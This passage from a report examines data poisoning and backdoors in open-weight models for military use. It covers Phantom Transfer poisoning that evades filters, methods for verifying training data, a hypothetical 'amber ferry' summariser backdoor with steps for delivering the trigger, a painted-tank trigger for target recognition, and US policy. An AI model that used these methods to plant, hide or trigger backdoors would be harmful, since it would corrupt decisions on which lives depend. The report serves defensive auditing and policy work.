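Leads for searching the training data can come from an incident, from intelligence about an enemy's websites, or from the model's weights. For example, an auditor could search the data for each trigger that Microsoft's scanner flags in the weights. If a flagged phrase appears in 250 strange documents from three new websites, someone probably planted it, but if it appears in thousands of ordinary pages, the model may just have learned a common phrase. Published data and weights are therefore more useful together than either is alone.

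A wrong lead gives false reassurance. If the auditor searches one group of websites and the enemy used another, the search finds nothing, but the rest of the collection is still unchecked. All four rows also hold only if a filter or a reader can recognise a poisoned document, which is not always possible.

### Poison that looks harmless

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues described an effect they called subliminal learning. They gave one language model, the teacher, a trait such as a fondness for owls, and had it write data with no connection to owls, such as strings of numbers. A second model, the student, acquired the fondness after training on the numbers. The effect mostly disappeared when the two models came from different model families, which seemed to make it less useful to an attacker.

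In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) removed much of that limit. They instructed a teacher model to feel positive about a target, such as Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom, and to answer briefly. It then answered prompts from Alpaca, a public set of 52,000 prompts for fine-tuning. The researchers discarded every answer that matched any of about 100 word patterns connected with the target, and every answer in which another language model detected the slightest favour towards it. The remaining examples look harmless. In one, the prompt is to convert 15 degrees Celsius to Fahrenheit, and the answer is "59°".

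They fine-tuned four models, including GPT-4.1 and the fully open OLMo 2, on these answers and asked each one 50 versions of "Name your favourite..." with a suitable category. Models trained on clean answers almost never named the target. The table gives the share of GPT-4.1's replies that named the target after training on data from Google's Gemma 3, for each of three treatments of the data.

| Target | 10% of examples removed at random | Examples removed by a model that knew the attack and the target | Every answer reworded by another model |
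|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 64% | 66% | 44% |
| Ronald Reagan | 80% | 64% | 60% |
| Stalin | 33% | 22% | 8% |
| United Kingdom | 50% | 56% | 44% |

Draganov and colleagues tried 11 defences. The main filters caught less than 6% of the poisoned examples and flagged clean data at about the same rate. The same kinds of filter caught every poisoned example in a conventional backdoor dataset, where an odd trigger word revealed the attack. Another defence, a classifier trained on real examples of the poison, stopped only the pro-Stalin attack.

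They also used this method to plant a backdoor that made the models favour Catholicism when a prompt mentioned Reagan. Direct questions to the finished model, such as what its favourite thing is, had raised suspicion in every test of models with a constant bias, but also in 30% of tests on a clean model. These questions worked much less well on the backdoored models.

The attack is limited in an important way because its success depends on the share of the data that is poisoned, not on the number of poisoned examples as in the 250-document study. Every example was poisoned in most of the tests, and half were in the backdoor test. A stranger who posts web pages could not supply that much of a developer's data, but a company that sells fine-tuning data could, and so could a tampered model used to write the data. FitzGerald and colleagues used language models to write the training records for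 EdgeRunner 20B. The experiments also planted only preferences, in models that gave short answers, and did not test whether human readers would notice. Nobody has shown that this method could teach a model to leave a unit out of a summary.

Knowing where data of this kind came from helps more than reading it. Banerjee and Aarne recommend recording which model generated each synthetic example. They pay particular attention to data from models related to the one being trained, because subliminal learning works best in that case. *Phantom Transfer* suggests that data from unrelated models deserves the same caution.

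### Whether the published data is the data that was used

A dishonest developer could train on poisoned examples and leave them out of the files it publishes. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) points out that the developer could also train secretly on private data first and present the result as the starting point of an honest run. The obvious check is to repeat the whole training run, which is very expensive. Even then, different weights would not prove dishonesty, because small variations in the hardware prevent two honest runs from ever producing exactly the same weights.

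Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, proposed a cheaper check. The developer gives an auditor its data, code and a series of checkpoints, and the auditor does three things:

- **Checks the starting point and the order of the data.** A random number calculated from the whole dataset fixes both. If the developer changes a single character in one document, the order changes completely, so it cannot easily construct a false dataset that fits the same checkpoints.
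- **Tests what each checkpoint remembers.** For a document d and weights W, the auditor calculates M(d, W) = (average loss on documents kept out of training) − (loss on d). This number tends to peak just after the model has trained on d, so the peaks should follow the order that the developer claims.
- **Retrains suspicious stretches.** The auditor starts from one checkpoint, trains on the declared data and measures how far the result is from the next checkpoint.

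In experiments on a 124-million-weight version of GPT-2, the new tests of training records exposed several kinds of false record. They add about 1.3% to the cost of the original training if the auditor samples 1% of the data. Earlier schemes had a worse weakness: according to *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024), a successful forgery makes a model appear to have both trained and not trained on the same examples.

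The method does not catch a backdoor that takes only a few examples. The memory test works only on documents that the auditor has, and the developer withholds the poisoned ones. Retraining detected an addition of 5% to one stretch of the GPT-2 run, but the addition was about 25 million tokens, roughly 60 times as many as the 250-document attack used. Choi and colleagues accept that their method cannot detect inserted backdoors, and that a developer could also hide one by changing the weights slightly. The method also does not cover reinforcement learning, because nobody knows that data before training begins.

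Cryptography offers stronger guarantees in principle. A zero-knowledge proof lets an auditor verify that a calculation was correct without seeing the private numbers. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes such a proof of a large model's full training as "prohibitively expensive". It cites a system that needs about 15 minutes to prove each training step of an older image model. At that rate, even the 18,000 steps of Choi and colleagues' small test run would take about six months to prove.

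Liang and colleagues therefore prove something easier, which is how well a model performs on a test. The developer commits to its weights, the auditor chooses the test questions, and the developer then proves how well those weights perform on them. For a model with 13 billion weights, the main parts of this calculation took 131 seconds to prove. The method prevents a developer from swapping in a better model for the test, but the proof does not cover the training data. The test would reveal the "amber ferry" backdoor only if the auditor happened to include the phrase in the questions.

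Published training data is good evidence against poisoning by outsiders, because an honest developer would unknowingly publish the poisoned documents with the rest. It is weak evidence against poisoning by the developer, or by an insider who controls what the developer publishes. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) leaves to future research how to prove that a model was not trained on a particular dataset.

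### What publication gives an attacker

Graf and colleagues warn that an attacker can test planned text against published filters before posting it. Banerjee and Aarne recommend keeping filters secret even inside the company by giving separate teams responsibility for different stages, so that no insider knows the whole system. They admit that this slows the work and concentrates power in the few people who understand all of it.

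A developer could compromise by publishing its data and its ordinary quality filters but keeping its tests for poison secret. An attacker could still learn something about those tests by posting many harmless variations of a text and checking which ones appear in the next release. But that takes months, and every trial leaves documents in a public collection where defenders can find them too.

Nobody has measured how much published filters help an attacker. But keeping the filters and training data secret would do little to stop a state that can recruit or hack a developer's staff, and it would leave outside researchers with no data to check for that state's poisoning.

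### Private disclosure and curated data

A developer can show its data to a government auditor without publishing it. This would suit proprietary developers and open-weight developers whose licences forbid them to redistribute some of their data. Attackers would gain nothing unless the auditor leaked the data. Choi and colleagues assume such an arrangement, in which the auditor sees everything and keeps it secret. They suggest running the checks on an isolated group of computers that both sides trust, so the full data never leaves it. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* warns that developers may still hesitate for commercial reasons.

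An auditor could also query data that it never sees. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, a proposal in which the developer first commits to its dataset and weights and proves that training on the dataset produced the weights. Auditors can later request any calculation on the data, with a proof that the answer is correct. After an incident, they could ask how many documents contain "amber ferry". For a large language model, the step that takes the most computation is again the proof that links the data to the weights. It would be easier for a developer to deposit a checksum of its dataset with the government before release. The developer could not then delete embarrassing documents undetected, though it could have left them out from the start.

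According to *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), other proposals certify only statistical properties of the data. These might show a buyer that a collection is largely propaganda, but 250 poisoned documents in a billion would not noticeably change them.

Private disclosure, like private inspection of weights, excludes outside researchers such as the Stanford group that examined LAION-5B without anyone's permission. A small ally would also have to trust the American auditor's findings. But for most models a ministry might buy, the only realistic alternative to private disclosure is no disclosure.

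The other alternative is to train only on data that somebody has checked, but people cannot check enough text for a large model. One person reading full-time would need roughly 600,000 years to read Beam's 23.8 trillion pre-training tokens. A developer could instead accept only trusted sources, but that would leave less text, and an enemy would then concentrate on poisoning those sources. Small models need less data, so a ministry might train one on carefully chosen text for a narrow task. It might be the size of Ai2's latest fully open models, which have between 275 million and 2.7 billion weights (Ai2, *Introducing Olmicro*, 30 November 2026).

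Curation is more practical for fine-tuning. Thirteen people could read EdgeRunner's 1.6 million training records in a year if they spent a minute on each. *Phantom Transfer* suggests that reading the records would not be enough if a tampered model had written them. A contractor could avoid that danger by using records written by known people, but this would cost more.

### Before release and after it

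Published training data gives a ministry a useful check for poisoning that happened before a model's release, provided that the developer is honest and investigators have a lead on the source, the trigger or the behaviour. If two base models suit a task equally well, the ministry has good reason to prefer the fully open one, because investigators could search its data after an incident. The benefit is too uncertain to justify choosing a much weaker model, since a search without a lead would probably miss a well-made backdoor. A fully open model also still needs other precautions.

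The original training data cannot show changes made to the model afterwards. If an insider at a contractor adds the "amber ferry" examples while fine-tuning Olmo 3 on field reports, a search of Dolma 3 and Dolci will not find them.

Published data makes it easier to find out which model a product came from. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that relies on models remembering text from late in training slightly better than text from early on. The test measures the probabilities a suspect model assigns to a sample of OLMo's or Pythia's training documents, then calculates how closely those probabilities follow the published training order. An unrelated model should show no such pattern, because the developer shuffled the documents. In tests on more than 40 fine-tuned versions of these models, all but six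 showed a pattern so strong that it would occur by chance less than once in 100 million trials.

The test needs only the suspect model's answers, so a ministry could use it on a product whose weights the contractor keeps secret. Like the tests that compare weights, it cannot show whether a version has been tampered with.

The ministry needs the data from the later stage to find tampering of this kind. The contractor cannot publish classified field reports, but it can show them to the ministry, which often supplied them in the first place. The contract could require the contractor to hand over every fine-tuning example along with the provenance record, and fine-tuning takes little enough compute that the ministry could repeat it. Proofs may become practical for fine-tuning sooner than for pre-training. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) calls adapters the natural starting point, because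 only a small file changes while the base model stays fixed, and a single certificate can cover every step. The certificate would show that the contractor used the examples it declared, but the ministry would still have to find the bad ones among them.

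## What a compromised model could do in a military system, and what limits the damage

A backdoor that gets past the checks on files, weights and training data does no harm until its trigger reaches the model and somebody acts on the wrong answer. An armed force can make both events less likely after the model enters service. But much of what the model processes will come from an enemy, who can include the trigger in what they say, write or show.

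### Why defence is a special case

The attacker may be a foreign state, which can recruit an employee at a contractor, test its backdoor against published scanners before planting it, and wait years for a result. It can also use simpler methods, such as hiding a tank under a net, which costs less than a backdoor, or having an agent inside a headquarters copy documents directly. A backdoor is worth the effort mainly where those methods fail or where many units use the same model.

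Hershkovitz describes dormant poisoning, which stays inactive until a crisis or a particular operation activates it. This suits military aims because an army might need a backdoor to work only once, such as by leaving one unit out of a summary on the first day of an invasion, whereas a criminal usually wants to profit from it repeatedly. At 100 reports a day, the brigade's summariser handles 36,500 a year, so a single bad summary would not noticeably change its accuracy figures. Peacetime exercises would probably miss the fault too, because the enemy does not write the reports used in them and so cannot include the trigger.

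Waiting is also risky for the attacker, who usually cannot check whether his backdoor still works. Fine-tuning or replacing the model may remove it, so he benefits if a force keeps the same version for years. Forces may do this because a new version needs fresh tests and approval, and disconnected units are hard to update. Keeping a model unchanged also helps the defender, because old test results still apply and a checksum will reveal any change. An update could introduce a backdoor. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance that the US National Security Agency wrote with American and allied partners, therefore recommends verifying a model again whenever new data or user feedback goes into it.

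Intelligence staff also have to read material that strangers and enemies produce. OODA Loop, summarising a report by *MIT Technology Review*, describes US Marines aboard ships in Asia who used generative AI to search thousands of unclassified articles, reports, images and videos. One captain used language models to translate and summarise foreign news. Khlaaf and colleagues mention a contractor, Primer, that advertised software for writing targeting reports from public sources, which are notorious for misinformation. Anyone who can get a story published may be able to expose such a system to a trigger.

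Finally, secrecy reduces the number of people who could notice a problem. Outside researchers cannot test the classified version that a brigade runs, and they will not hear about its mistakes.

### An offline summariser

Suppose an enemy intelligence service takes a popular open-weight model that handles both text and images, plants two backdoors in it, and publishes the result as an improved version. A contractor likes its benchmark scores and builds two products on it. One summarises text for a brigade on laptops with no internet connection, and the other labels vehicles in drone photographs.

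Because the service cannot know years ahead which unit it will want to hide, it trains the model to leave out any unit that appears in the same sentence as "amber ferry". The attack then has to succeed at five steps.

| Step | What the attacker needs | A check that could stop it | With a proprietary model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The contractor chooses a base model | A tampered copy that looks better than the original | Comparing the files with the developer's signed ones | There are no strangers' copies to choose, but an insider at the developer could plant the same backdoor |
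| The contractor fine-tunes and compresses it | A backdoor that survives both | Scanning the finished files, not just the base model | The developer does or supervises the work, and outsiders cannot rehearse it on the real weights |
| The ministry tests the product | Test reports that do not contain the trigger | Letting testers write their own reports and search the weights for triggers | Testers may see only answers, which rules out many searches |
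| The trigger arrives in a report | A source that the brigade monitors | Rewording reports before the model reads them | No difference |
| An officer reads the summary | A reader who does not open the original | Comparing the units in the report with those in the summary | No difference for an installed copy |

The second step is less of an obstacle than it looks, because the service has the same tampered model that the contractor downloaded. It can fine-tune its own copy on public military documents, compress it with ordinary tools and test whether the backdoor survives, though it must still guess what the contractor will do to the model.

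The enemy could deliver the trigger by telling his radio operators to use "amber ferry" as a code name on a channel he expects the brigade to intercept, or by placing the phrase in a local news story. The phrase then has to come through transcription and translation unchanged, and a translator might turn "amber" into "yellow". A careful attacker would choose a phrase that translators don't change, such as the name of a village.

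The ministry could have a different model reword each report before the possibly compromised model processes it. This might remove an exact trigger phrase, but it would preserve a subject such as a river crossing, so it would not stop a backdoor that responds to the subject. Rewording could also introduce mistakes.

At the last step, the ministry can catch the omission without knowing the trigger. A short conventional program could list every unit in the report and warn the officer if the summary leaves one out. This works because the ministry knows in advance that a missing unit matters. The program would not detect a summary that reduced a battalion to a company or changed "will attack" to "may attack".

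A second model could catch some of those errors. The NSA and its partners recommend combining several distinct models, because poisoned inputs may affect only some of them. Suppose two untampered summarisers each independently miss a unit in 2% of reports. At the brigade's workload, they would disagree about four times a day, and an officer could check all four reports. But after months of trivial alarms, he might stop checking. The two models must also have different origins, since models built on the same tampered base would probably leave out the same unit.

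### What isolation can and cannot stop

Disconnecting the laptops from the internet stops attacks that need a connection, such as ProjectDiscovery's downloaded script or a model that sends passwords to an enemy.

A compromised model can omit a unit from its summary of a report as easily when it is isolated as when it is connected to a network. Staff introduce the trigger themselves when they load the report, and the harm is done once an officer believes the summary.

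In The Western Journal's *'More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons'*, two advocates of offline models focus on the first kind of attack. Tyler Saltsman, chief executive of EdgeRunner, warns against relying on internet-connected commercial AI and recommends what his company sells, small local models trained for military work. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, prefers disconnected systems built for one task because a connected model could expose secrets or give attackers a way in. He adds that human oversight is "not a magic solution" if operators cannot understand the system or reliably override it, a warning that applies to offline models too.

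A model isolated from the internet may still be connected to the rest of a classified network. If it has permission to change files or send messages, it could corrupt other records there, and a later reader might treat those records as independent confirmation of its output. A summariser only needs to read reports and display text, so the ministry can deny it all other permissions. Isolation also prevents the attacker from seeing the summary, so he has to move the hidden unit without knowing whether the attack worked.

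An installed proprietary model has the same advantages and drawbacks as an installed open one. A hosted model cannot run on a disconnected laptop. Its provider can replace a faulty model, but that helps only after somebody has noticed the missing units.

### Target recognition

The contractor's second product receives photographs from a drone, draws a box around each vehicle and labels it. The planted rule makes it label a tank as a lorry when a certain pattern appears on the tank's roof. ExecutiveGov cites a related example from the Modern War Institute at West Point, in which an adversary manipulates how its vehicles look in the images used to train a recognition system.

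This trigger is easier to deliver than a phrase, because an enemy can paint it on their own tanks, but the pattern has to show up clearly enough on camera. If each pixel covers a 5-centimetre square of ground, a pattern one metre square fills 400 pixels. From a greater height, where each pixel covers a 25-centimetre square, it fills only 16. Mud, shadow or a net could hide it completely. The attacker would therefore need training pictures of the pattern at many sizes and angles, and in different light.

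A second sensor makes the attacker's task harder. Paint that stands out in a colour photograph may be barely visible to a thermal camera, which would still show a hot engine. If a separate model labels the thermal image, the system can warn the operator when the two labels differ. This protection is weaker if one model combines both images before labelling the vehicle, since the attacker could train that model to give more weight to the painted pattern than to the heat.

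Human approval protects better against false alarms than against missed targets. If the enemy put a trigger on a bus to make the model call it a tank, an operator who looked at the photograph before approving a strike could see that it was a bus. But when the model calls a tank a lorry, the software that ranks possible targets may never show anyone the photograph.

Staff can look for targets the model has missed by inspecting some of the images it labels harmless. Suppose 20 of 10,000 such images contain a disguised tank. If staff inspect 100 at random, they have about an 18% chance of seeing at least one tank. Inspecting 1,000 raises the chance to about 88%, but that is a lot of work during a battle, so it is more practical to concentrate on places where other intelligence suggests tanks should be.

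A proprietary model would keep a ministry from using copies supplied by strangers and would deny an outside enemy the exact weights, though privately retraining an open-weight model reduces that advantage. Neither option stops an enemy from changing what the camera sees. Camouflage might fool even a clean model, so a second sensor is useful whether or not anyone suspects a backdoor.

### Errors in real operations

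There appears to be no confirmed public case of a poisoned or tampered open-weight model reaching a fielded military system. The four main cases Hershkovitz describes are all civilian. In one, a 2018 study, researchers altered medical data to mislead a model that sets doses of warfarin, a blood thinner.

The lack of a public case is weak evidence of how often such attacks happen, because an armed force might not detect a backdoor, could mistake its effect for an ordinary error, and would have reasons to keep a discovery secret. It also does little to support claims that adversaries are already carrying out such attacks.

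In 2026, a flawed intelligence report almost led the US military to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), which relays a CNN story based on four anonymous sources. Nobody has reported poisoning or tampering in this case, but it gives some idea of how a wrong answer can influence a military decision.

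Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* gives CNN's account in more detail. During the war with Iran, a special operations analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst used AI again to turn this into a standard intelligence report, which officials treated as genuine. Aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when a closer look by officials revealed the mistake. CNN could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government tool.

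The second use of AI probably did as much damage as the first, because it put an unchecked answer into a format that readers associate with checked intelligence. A visible note that a chatbot had identified the cargo, with links to the original intercepts, might have prompted somebody to check earlier. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* reports that, according to CNN's sources, similar errors had happened before and the services have no common guidelines for catching them.

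Officials caught this error because it led to an armed operation, which gave them a reason to re-examine the report. The summariser's omission would not prompt a similar review, because a commander who does not know about a unit will not order an operation against it.

Outdated data can lead to deaths even when no one has attacked a model. The Decoder reports that American targeters missed a note identifying a building as a school because the tool containing the note was not linked to the official target database. The imagery was seven years old, according to the *New York Times*. Anyone investigating a suspected backdoor would first have to rule out such failures.

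Hershkovitz recommends that agencies assume some poisoning will occur and run exercises in which AI gives analysts plausible but unreliable answers. The brigade, for example, could secretly remove a unit from several summaries during an exercise and record how long the staff take to notice. This would test the people and procedures around the model without requiring anyone to find a real backdoor first.

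### DARPA's SABER programme

DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, notes in *Sharpening AI Warfighting Advantage on the Battlefield* (2025) that most experiments on attacks against AI take place in laboratories, where researchers control the data and can see inside the model. It started the SABER programme to find out what an enemy could do in the field. On the programme's page, *SABER*, the agency says that such attacks "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings" and that the risks to battlefield systems "remain largely unknown".

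SABER is meant to create an AI red team that serves as an example for others. A red team attacks a system as an enemy would, to find its weaknesses. This one will target self-driving ground vehicles and drones that the military could deploy within one to three years. SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* describes a plan of about two years. After four months of preparation, the team spends nine months on four exercises against ground vehicles, then repeats the work with drones and writes up its methods.

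The programme's manager, Nathaniel Bastian, told SIGNAL that defenders have focused too much on the model. An enemy could instead manipulate the surroundings, the sensors, the data or the communication links. The painted tank attack is an example, since it needs both a fault in the model and an enemy who controls what the camera sees.

According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), the red team must consider several sensors together, including colour cameras and lidar (laser ranging) on the ground vehicles and colour and thermal cameras on the drones. DARPA also plans to give the team different amounts of information about each system, to measure how much access helps an attacker. If a team with full access does far better than one without, the case for keeping weights secret will be stronger.

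No results appear to be public yet. DARPA was still answering bidders' questions in April 2025, so a two-year programme would run into 2027. Its findings will also be more relevant to vehicles and drones than to summarisers.

### Advice and binding rules

The most detailed official advice on poisoned data is the May 2025 guidance that the NSA wrote with CISA, the FBI and the cyber agencies of Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance is voluntary, and CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) only "encouraged" defence companies and owners of national security systems to review it.

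The guidance tells organisations to record where data came from, sign each revision and check the hashes (checksums) of downloaded files. Before using another company's foundation model, they should obtain assurances about its data and consider requiring a formal certificate that it contains no known compromised material. Such a certificate gives limited protection because it covers only known material, and an honest developer could sign it without having noticed the 250 documents that an enemy planted.

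The agencies also suggest adding clean data until it outnumbers the poisoned examples and the model "forgets" them. This advice looks weaker because Souly and colleagues later found that the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share. Another suggestion is to trust a picture and its caption only if they appear together on many websites, but a state that runs many websites could arrange that. The agencies call filtering malicious data "a best-effort endeavor".

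Binding American requirements come mainly from the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025. Most of its AI security provisions first require the Pentagon to produce a document.

| Measure | Who has to act | What it requires | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint guidance | Nobody | Nothing; it recommends provenance records, signatures and supplier assurances | May 2025 |
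| Section 1512 | The Pentagon | A security policy for its AI systems that covers poisoning, counterfeit parts, jailbreaks and unauthorised access | Policy due within 180 days; report due by 31 August 2026 |
| Section 1513 | The Pentagon, then its contractors | A security framework, followed by contract rules that enforce it | Progress report to Congress due within 180 days |
| Section 1533 | The Pentagon | A team to oversee AI models, and a framework with testing procedures and security requirements | Team due by June 2026; framework due by June 2027 |

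The entry for Section 1512 takes its list of risks from the Congressional Research Service (2026) and its dates from AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025). WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025) describes Section 1533. The dates are deadlines and do not show that the Pentagon met them.

Section 1513 matters most to suppliers. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), requires the framework to cover insider threats, data poisoning, tampering and theft. According to Mondaq, the Pentagon must then write the framework into its procurement regulations and its cybersecurity certification scheme for contractors. Until then, Section 1513 itself places no new duty on contractors.

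The section defines a covered AI system to include its weights, source code and training data, but it does not require suppliers to deliver an inventory of those components. An inventory would help officers trace a compromised base model, and the Pentagon could require one when it writes the contract rules.

The law also applies only to companies that have an agreement with the Pentagon. It would cover the contractor that sold the brigade its summariser, but not whoever uploaded the tampered copy or a developer that only published the original. The contractor would have to answer for a model whose training data it may never have seen. The developer of a proprietary model is more likely to have its own contract, so the Pentagon could directly question the people who trained the model.

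Another American check exempts open models, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). In August 2026 the Trump administration told leading developers that it would review new models for their ability to help make biological weapons or break into classified systems and nuclear communications. Even if the review covered open models, tests of this kind would probably miss backdoors.

British and NATO rules are more general. The UK Ministry of Defence's 2024 directive on dependable AI, JSP 936, governs how the ministry develops and uses AI. NATO members adopted principles in 2021 that call for AI to be traceable and reliable, but these do not specify a test for backdoors or a component list that suppliers must provide.

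A House Armed Services Committee draft for the fiscal 2027 defence act proposes a Pentagon programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. If one brigade found a unit missing from a summary, it would probably assume an ordinary mistake. If several brigades reported the same omission, investigators could compare the reports behind the summaries and might find "amber ferry" in all of them.
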